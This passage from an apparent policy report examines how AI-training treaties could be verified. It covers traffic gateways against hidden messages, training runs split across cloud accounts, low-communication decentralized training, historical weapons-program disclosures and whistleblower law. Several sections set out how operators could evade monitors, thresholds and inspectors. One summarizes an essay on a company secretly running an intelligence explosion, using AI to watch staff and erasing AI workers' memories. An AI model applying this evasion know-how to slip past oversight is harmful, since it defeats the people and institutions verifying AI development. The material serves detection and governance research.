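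The gateway also has to use random numbers to overwrite parts of the network traffic that could carry hidden messages. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

The gateway would make a secretly trained model hard to take out of the building, because no declared job would explain the traffic, but it would not stop the training run itself. The company could still use the model inside the building and send out short results, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend further monitoring of the network between the chips. They also assume that guards or sensors block any other way out, such as a radio link.

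Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, and other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### One job divided among cloud accounts

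A developer that rents its chips could divide a training run among several accounts or cloud companies, so that each sees only a small job. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. They argue that cloud companies could detect it under five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
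- These companies can measure each job's computation, duration and network traffic without seeing its contents.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

One proposed method first sorts jobs by total computation, computing speed and the rate at which the machines exchange data. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the method would track jobs from 10^24 FLOP upwards, so that the pieces of a divided run remain visible.

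The central body then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines successive jobs, and also simultaneous jobs if they exchange enough data. Ten successive jobs of 10^25 FLOP, each at a different company, would add up to 10^26 FLOP and lead to an inspection. A separate limit on computing speed flags customers before they reach that total. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, or some 2,600 H100s.

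They conclude that the method works against every way of dividing up training that they considered, except when the parts need almost no communication with each other. They argue that a customer who disguises a job can add false activity but cannot remove the computation that training requires. This argument is convincing for computation but less so for communication, because better training methods can reduce the amount needed. They reached these conclusions by reasoning from the assumptions and did not test the method on cloud records.

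Some of the assumptions look optimistic. Many smaller cloud companies now rent out AI chips, and a few that failed to report could leave large gaps. The method adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on know-your-customer rules that reveal who is behind a front company. It would also flag many honest businesses, because a large inference service easily exceeds the speed limit. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could reduce the number of false alarms.

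### The reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights based on the rewards it earns. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. A test that separates training from inference therefore catches less of a modern training run than it would have in 2023. The developer could generate the attempts on machines it had declared as serving customers and adjust the weights on far fewer chips elsewhere.

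This affects several of the methods. A limit on communication between racks allows text through, and the model's attempts are mostly text. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs does not include reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures do not show how well the classifier would recognize it. Shavit's idea of committing to the training data in advance is also hard to apply, because the model generates the data as it learns. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but a verifier can't include that computation in the total if it has mistaken it for serving customers.

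The best reply is to ask whether the chips are running the declared inference, since showing that they are running inference of some kind proves little. A model in training keeps changing, so its attempts would not match the declared model when the verifier re-ran them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three standards, any one of which it expects would make such training impractical with current algorithms:

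- The verifier accounts for more than 95 percent of the site's computation or memory.
- Reruns leave less than 0.01 percent of the output unexplained, compared with about 1 percent in current prototypes.
- The verifier wipes the machines' memory every few minutes and restores only approved models.

When the essay was first written, nobody was known to have demonstrated any of these. In a later note, the author called the memory accounts and the more exact reruns probably workable and said prototypes were likely within months. In the essay, the author guessed that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that got around such controls, and perhaps much less if AI systems did the research.

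A verifier could also limit how much data any single output may depend on. An ordinary answer depends on the approved model and perhaps a million tokens of text at most. A model trained on a trillion tokens depends on a million times as much. The limit would also apply to reinforcement learning, because the updated weights depend on all the attempts used to compute them.

### What the verifier learns

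These methods vary in how much they reveal about an honest company. Sensor readings reveal the timing and scale of a company's training, but not its weights or data. More detailed physical measurements can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the model the chip was running. Coarse readings, such as one per second, are therefore preferable if they are enough to recognize training.

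The verifier can learn almost nothing about a company's work from hashes alone. Inspecting the data behind them is more sensitive. Shavit proposes that the company load its records into a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. Programs there could check the total computation, search the training data for forbidden material or test the model's abilities, and report only the results.

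Such a facility would be hard to build for two rival states. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable opponent has not tampered with a chip. The facility would also hold, if only briefly, the most valuable secrets of every company it inspected. The two sides can reduce the damage from a compromised machine by restricting what it may report. If each check produces a single yes or no, 3,200 checks release at most 3,200 bits, or about five or six lines of text.

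## Training spread over many small sites

Inspectors can look for large buildings because developers ordinarily train models on chips kept close together. An operator who could train one model on many small clusters far apart would need no large building, and each cluster might be too small for the authorities to notice or register. Several groups have openly trained models this way, mostly to pool chips that no single member could afford, and their results show how well the method works so far.

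### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually put copies of a model on different groups of chips and feed each copy different data. The copies average their gradients after every step, and the next step has to wait for the slowest copy. With many copies, one exchange takes roughly

2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, each exchange would take about 8 days. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take some 5,000 years. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, links between servers in a data center carry tens of gigabytes a second, thousands of times more than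 the home connection.

Large companies build fast private links between distant sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join data centers in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a 10 GW run divided among a dozen sites. Sites that large would still be easy to see from above. Training over the ordinary internet, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate development, is the kind that could make a run hard to find.

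### How low-communication training works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. Each site then works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these differences:

new weights = old weights − step size × average of (old weights − each site's weights).

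If the step size is 1, the new weights are the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

Later methods also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and an update for the whole 72-billion-parameter model from 290 GB to about 2 GB. Each site stored what it had not sent and added most of it to later updates. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

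Agora divides the model itself among computers. Each computer holds a few layers, compresses its results about a hundredfold, and passes them to the next one, so computers with little memory can help train a model that none of them could hold alone.

### What the operator loses

Between exchanges the copies drift apart, and the average of several good sets of weights can be worse than any one of them. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that using eight copies instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, then

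compute needed ÷ compute needed with one copy ≈ (number of copies)^0.195.

The ratio is about 2.5 for 100 copies, 3.8 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. The last figure is Epoch AI's own, from a projection it calls naive. The loss seems to be smaller for larger models, which would make these figures too high, but nobody has published a test with hundreds of copies of a large model. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) try to limit the loss by having each copy exchange smaller updates with more partners and change partners every round. Their main test used 32 copies of a model with 134 million parameters, less than 1/500 the size of Covenant-72B.

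A small site also has limited memory. If each site must hold a whole copy of the model, the operator has to choose a small model and train it on far more data than is efficient. Splitting the model among sites avoids this, but then the sites have to communicate throughout each training step. In its public run, Agora processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

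### Runs carried out in the open

The table lists four of the largest or most recent training runs conducted over the internet. The compute figures for Consilience and Pluralis-8B are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of a 5×10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP | 0.01% |
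| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 FLOP | 0.005% |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the approach can produce a useful model. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse on several tests of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is years behind the frontier.

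Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, and at least 70 participants contributed over its course, but no more than 20 at a time. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. Pluralis-8B, the run that Avraham and colleagues used to test Agora, came closer to volunteers sharing home computers. Its 330 machines were mostly consumer hardware and came and went over 40 days, but together they did only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation.

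In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record, claiming that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and has begun retraining it in public. Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters, and a model of that size would need about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. Growth seems to have slowed since. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier, which is growth of about fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to project the earlier rate far ahead.

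### Rahman's study

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute modeled what a determined operator could do with these methods. He concludes that training on unregistered clusters could exceed every current or proposed compute threshold, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

Rahman fitted the model's main efficiency losses to training runs with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to runs with 10 to 300 times as many parameters and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, which appeared after he had built the first version, provided a partial check. It compressed its updates about nine times as much as he had assumed, with little loss of quality, and he changed the assumption to match. But it used at most 20 copies, so it is weak evidence about how hundreds of copies would drift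 apart, which is the largest source of loss in most of his scenarios.

Splitting a model among sites adds uncertainty. For one large configuration of this kind, more cautious assumptions about compression cut the estimated useful compute by about half. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the precise figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The finding is more reliable for the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times Covenant-72B's compute, than for the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute.

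He acknowledges that three of his assumptions favor the operator. He assumes that the operator has tens of trillions of tokens of good training text and never has to repeat any, that all sites finish their work at the same moment, and that the operator is willing to train for up to two years, although informants and inspectors have more chances to discover a longer run.

The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

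longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending).

At today's growth rates, the longest worthwhile training run is about four and a half months. A developer who trains for longer would do better to wait and start with improved chips and methods. Rahman assumes a treaty that slows this growth, which extends the limit to 740 days. A successful treaty would therefore also give violators more time to train. He finds that even a six-month run would pass the thresholds, though it would produce a weaker model.

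A model trained with enough compute to pass a threshold may not be as capable as others above it. Because small sites favor small models trained on too much data for their size, Rahman also estimates how much compute ordinary training would need to produce a model of the same quality. At the largest scales, it would need far less than the operator's total. This estimate depends on a formula fitted to runs of up to 6×10^23 FLOP, and he warns that it could be wrong in either direction.

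### Remedies

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
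| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. A chip registry suits this problem because a scattered run wastes computing power and so needs more chips than a run in one place. Many older chips would still escape location checks, though. Whistleblower programs benefit from the number of sites, since people who might talk have to equip and maintain each one. Inspectors who find one site may find evidence there that leads to the rest. Some newer training methods allow a run to continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

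Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Existing rules and other proposals, including a draft treaty by his colleague Aaron Scher and others that sets the limit at 16 H100s, measure only computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster below that limit can still hold a large model. Operators who stayed below both limits would have to train smaller models or split them among more sites. Rahman estimates that they would need about five times as many sites for the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. This would deter some private groups, but a state could probably afford it.

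Rahman expects the memory rule to spare ordinary research equipment, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB. But by his figures, a newer server with eight chips of the B200's generation has about 1,540 GB and the speed of 18 H100s, which exceeds both limits, so honest owners of a single such server would have to register. Every participant in Covenant-72B, the largest open run, would also have to register, so that run does not show that anyone can train at that scale on clusters small enough to avoid registration.

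Bandwidth caps would hurt private operators, but Rahman rejects them because they would have to make household connections far slower than they are now. Caps are more practical inside a declared data center. At the proposed limit of 100 KB a second per rack, sending a single Covenant-72B update would take more than five hours. Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because most internet traffic is encrypted and low-communication training is designed to send little data.

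### Whether such runs will stay behind

Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet could technically reach frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. It compares such projects with Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulated proteins and at its peak could have completed a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* is more dismissive. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist that many in secret.

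These arguments are convincing for volunteers and consumer devices but weaker for a rich company or a state, which can buy AI chips without recruiting anyone. Epoch AI and Rahman also disagree less than they seem to, because a run can stay far behind the frontier and still break a law whose threshold is fixed. The compute figure in the Folding@home comparison, for example, is twice the European threshold. An operator confident of hiding one large site would have little reason to accept the lost efficiency of scattered training, so the method matters most where verifiers have become good at finding large sites.

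The size of the next open runs will help show who is right about scale. If the largest grows 20-fold in the year after Covenant-72B, it will reach about 10^25 FLOP by March 2027, but with fivefold growth it will reach only 2.4×10^24. A test with several hundred copies of a model of 70 billion parameters or more would reveal more about covert runs, because it would measure the loss that Rahman had to extrapolate. If that loss turned out much larger than he assumes, scattered training above 10^26 FLOP would be too wasteful for almost anyone. Developers might also learn to split a model of that size among small sites with little loss, which would make registration by memory a much weaker obstacle and leave verifiers more dependent on chip records and on people who knew about the run.

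## Whistleblowers, defectors and intelligence

A person who knows about a covert training run can report it even if the chips are spread across many buildings. Nobody has yet publicly exposed a large AI training run that broke a law or treaty, so the best evidence comes from weapons programs that governments hid from inspectors and rivals.

### How secret weapons programs came to light

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, but kept developing them through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and said so in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in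 Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described the program. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly enriching uranium, partly with giant magnets. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then abandoned it, so foreign agencies were not looking for it. They knew that Iraq was shopping for other nuclear equipment, and in March 1990 a sting operation in London caught its agents buying parts for detonators. Outsiders learned of the magnets only in mid-1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War, when a defector described them and inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away.

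Iraq's biological weapons took longer to uncover, even with inspectors in the country. In early 1995 the inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported almost 40 tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July that it had made biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missiles with the agents.

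An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors visited it the following February. Western agencies were already watching Iran's second enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, when Iran declared it in September 2009. In Syria, American analysts had noticed a large square building in the desert on satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of a nuclear reactor inside the building. Its agents had reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the building that September.

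| Program | Began | First outside suspicion | Confirmed | Delay | Source of the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, counting from the treaty | 1979–80 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Late 1980s | 1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspectors |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1985 | By 1990 | 1995 | 10 years | Supplier records, then a defector |
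| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 or earlier | 2003 | 3 years | An exile group, then inspectors |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | Not public | 2009 | 3 years | Undisclosed intelligence |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | By 2006 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from an official's computer |

The median delay is seven and a half years. Some of these dates are uncertain, and the delays depend on the starting point chosen. Inspectors later concluded that Iran had worked on enrichment in secret since 1985, and counting from then would raise the delay for Natanz from 3 years to 18.

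People clearly supplied the decisive evidence in two of the six cases, the Soviet program and Iraqi enrichment. The count rises to four if it includes Hussein Kamel, who filled the gaps left by supplier records, and the exile group, which may only have repeated what an intelligence agency told it. No satellite or other remote sensor is publicly known to have settled any of the six cases by itself. Satellites did help agencies find or watch the sites in Iran and Syria, so agencies usually used instruments to identify what needed explaining, then relied on a person or a document to explain it.

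Instruments are much better at detecting violations that emit a strong signal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the international network of test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. A training run produces no signal comparable to the shock wave of a nuclear explosion.

The same paper gives a reason to think that few nuclear programs have stayed secret. A state that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know about its weapons, and of the ten states widely thought to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. The developer of a secret AI model has no such reason to announce it.

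### Confident suspicions that were wrong

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in 2003, investigators found no stockpiles. The claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Iraq did buy aluminum tubes, but the CIA thought they were for enriching uranium when they were for rockets. Iraq's earlier deception also made its denials hard to believe.

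The Iraqi case shows how much the strength of evidence depends on whether reports come from separate sources. Suppose one in 50 suspect sites hosts a covert run, and each informant would report 60 percent of real runs but also wrongly accuse 5 percent of innocent sites. A single report raises the probability of a covert run from 2 percent to about 20 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to about 75 percent. If both reports come from the same person, the probability stays at about 20 percent, however many agencies repeat the claim.

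Informants also have their own motives. An exile may want a war, an engineer may want asylum, and a competitor may want inspectors to disrupt a rival. A verifier should therefore prefer tips it can check, such as a building's address or the serial numbers of the chips inside.

### Who would know about a covert run

Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 on Meta's list for Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google DeepMind's list for Gemini. The companies define "contributor" in different ways, and the lists probably leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centers.

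The following is a rough estimate for a covert run on 29,000 chips at a new site. Only the range for researchers and engineers draws on the published lists.

| Group | People | What they would know | Could they tell it was forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, lawyers and finance staff | 10–50 | The purpose, the cost and what the operator declared | Usually |
| Researchers and engineers | 50–300 | The model's size and the length of the run | Yes, if they knew what the operator had declared |
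| Data center technicians | 50–100 | The number of chips and how busy they were | Rarely |
| Builders and electricians | 500–1,500 | The power supply and cooling | Only if data centers had to be declared |
| Suppliers and shippers | 50–200 | Orders and delivery addresses | Only if the buyer's story did not fit |
| Utility staff | 10–50 | The electrical load | As for suppliers |

By this estimate, between about 700 and 2,200 people would know something, but only 60 to 350 would be well placed to recognize a violation. An operator that rented its chips would need no builders and few suppliers. It could also falsely tell its researchers that it had reported the run. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read their employer's declarations about their own work so they could notice false ones.

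Violators who needed to defeat security features built into the chips might have to recruit from a profession so small that a verifier could get to know most of its members. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more.

How likely each person is to talk matters as much as how many know. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons program. If 30,000 people worked there for 14 years, the program had one decisive defection in about 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 287 would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of producing a defector in a year. Most of the Soviet workers knew only a small part of the program and few could travel abroad, so this rate would be far too low for a company in San Francisco, though it may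 not be for a state project with similar controls.

### Secret progress inside a company

The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI company could hide a period in which AI systems did most of its research and improved extremely fast. The company might want to avoid panic, regulation or nationalization, keep foreign spies away, or stop rivals from racing harder. It would need few human researchers, because a small team could direct thousands of AI workers. Unlike people, those workers could not leave the building or refuse to be questioned, and the company could erase their memories. It could also use AI to monitor its remaining staff and keep likely whistleblowers away from the project.

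The essay takes up five objections:

- Powerful models may need training on customers' use, which would require releasing them.
- Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway.
- Too many employees would know.
- The data centers would be visible.
- Investors would want to see products and growing revenue.

The author responds to the objection about employees by arguing that AI would replace most of them. Data centers would reveal little, because those that serve customers look much like those that run internal research, and most construction would happen before the secret period began. The company could fund itself by selling weaker models or working for a few clients in fields such as finance. The author still considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

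The strongest objection seems to be funding. The essay's main scenario costs $10 billion to $100 billion, and few investors would provide that much without learning what it was for. A listed company would also risk liability if it misled its shareholders. Neither problem would stop a company that already earned tens of billions a year from older models.

Automation would greatly weaken the check that employees provide. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one spoke up would be 94 percent for 287 people, 57 percent for GPT-4's 85 core contributors, and just under 10 percent for a team of ten. Those ten would probably also be the people the company's leaders trusted most.

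Baker and colleagues point out that even if AI did all the engineering, some people would still be involved, including leaders, technicians and those who oversee the AI systems. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A company could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the violation. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI researchers would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human ones. Inspectors would need access to the company's systems for this monitoring.

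A leaker also has to persuade people, and the essay notes that the public might dismiss a claim of runaway progress as the usual AI hype. A commenter adds that a company could arrange false leaks so that people would ignore a true one. Other readers reply that internal papers or logs of the model at work would be convincing. Proving that a covert training run took place is easier than proving what a model can do, because a regulator can compare a cloud bill or a chip inventory with what the company declared.

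### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law, but much of what worries AI employees breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Later that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

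Three measures would matter most to someone who wanted to report a covert run.

| Measure | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | In force since January 2026 |
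| EU AI Office channel | People who learned of the breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office, anonymously if they wish | Open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, weak security or an unaddressed serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Pending |

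SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against covered employees or silence them by contract. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the law does not cover most of the engineers who train the models. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on the hidden Texas run from the earlier example, in which the company broke state law by leaving its model out of the summaries it owes the state. SB 53 would not protect her unless her job was to manage safety risks. California's general whistleblower law probably would, because it protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state law. A technician in Texas could not rely on either law with much confidence.

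The European channel is open to contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. But it accepts only reports of breaches of the AI Act, and a company that uses a model only internally and keeps it off the EU market may not have committed any. An American engineer could still send a tip, but European law would offer her little protection if her employer in California fired her.

The US Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect the widest range of people, because it defines an employer so broadly that it would cover builders and utility workers too. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, go to court. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay and compensation for their legal costs. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away or force them into arbitration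 first. That would address the nondisclosure and severance agreements that, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, deter people from going to the government.

The bill would not protect someone who went to a journalist, and it does not mention international inspectors. A bigger gap for covert training is that no general federal law requires developers to report large runs, so hiding one would not by itself break federal law. An employee who reported a hidden run would therefore have to reasonably believe that the company was failing to deal with a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to judge before anyone has tested the model. A federal duty to report large runs would close this gap.

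Proving retaliation is difficult under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave another reason, which she denies. The bill would make such cases easier to win by adopting the rules for airline whistleblowers. An employee would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

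Senator Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed, would have let whistleblowers sue, Broadband Breakfast reports.

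### Who reports, and whether rewards help

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from several industries. At least 90 percent were employees of the organization they reported, and most of these were executives or mid-level staff. At least two thirds reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Even so, continuous wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers, and 13 percent received death threats.

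The sample includes only famous cases in which somebody came forward, so it cannot show how often employees stay silent. The scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans, for example, would not appear in it. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limit, and warn that the low share of anonymous whistleblowers (13 percent) probably reflects journalists' preference for named people.

They recommend paying AI whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any penalty that results from their reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial fraud. Scher says the SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. None of the three measures in the table offers such a reward. The formula would work badly where penalties are small. With California's maximum of $1 million, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. A European fine of $60 million would bring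 a reward of $6 million to $18 million. If a state committed the violation, there might be no fine to share, and the verifier would need its own fund for rewards.

Moral conviction may matter more than money. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases and a financial one in 27 percent, though rewards were rarely available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly relies on the possibility that people working on a secret run will fear what they are building.

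### Following money and orders

A covert run also leaves records with people who don't know what they are helping to build. In Iraq's purchases of bacterial nutrients, inspectors found evidence they had not found on their visits. In 2003 American and British agencies had a ship searched on its way to Libya and found parts for uranium centrifuges. Libya gave up its nuclear program two months later. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and the hiring of AI researchers.

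Some proposals would adapt the system that banks use against money laundering. Banks report suspicious transactions to a government office, which can link reports that mean little separately. An equivalent office for AI could combine company registers, customs records, building permits, grid applications and job advertisements. It might notice that a new company with no customers is importing servers, has asked for 50 MW of power, and shares an owner with the buyer of a disused factory.

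Combining records can reduce false alarms. Suppose an office checks 20,000 companies against five kinds of record, each of which flags 60 percent of violators and 5 percent of innocent companies. Using only one kind of record would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the office investigated only companies flagged by at least three of the five, it would have about 23 false alarms and catch 68 percent of violators. This assumes that the flags are independent, but an honest data center company could trigger several at once because it also buys chips, power and cooling. The office would have to remove declared data centers first, then look for companies whose purchases did not fit their stated business.

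Banking also shows how such a system can produce more reports than investigators can handle. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, partly because banks face penalties for missing a case but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. AI has far fewer suppliers and much larger transactions, so a billion-dollar order for chips is hard to overlook, although front companies can split it into smaller orders.

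Intelligence services can also target the people who keep the records. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that the chief executive had been a target. Whatever the investigation finds, a verifier that relies on a supplier's records depends partly on the independence of the supplier's staff.

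Baker and colleagues recommend checking whether an organization's spending makes sense for its stated aims. An AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations, for example, would need to explain why. Accountants can forge documents, but then more people know the secret. Police could also run sting operations. Scher suggests targeting researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to supply one. Even a few stings would make violators less sure they could trust any new recruit or seller.

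### Informants in states that punish them

Legal protection does little for an engineer whose own government is running the covert project. The Iraqi defector Hussein Kamel returned home in February 1996 after promises of a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. Democracies also punish people who expose secret programs. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear program to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him from Italy.

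An ordinary encrypted message may not be safe for someone whose computer and home are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose that the state under inspection regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that guards outside could not tell who had talked. Inside, employees could check declarations about their own work. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on which questions the verifier could ask. If the state sent impostors or left people out, the verifier might notice from publications and social media, and any impostor could reveal the deception.

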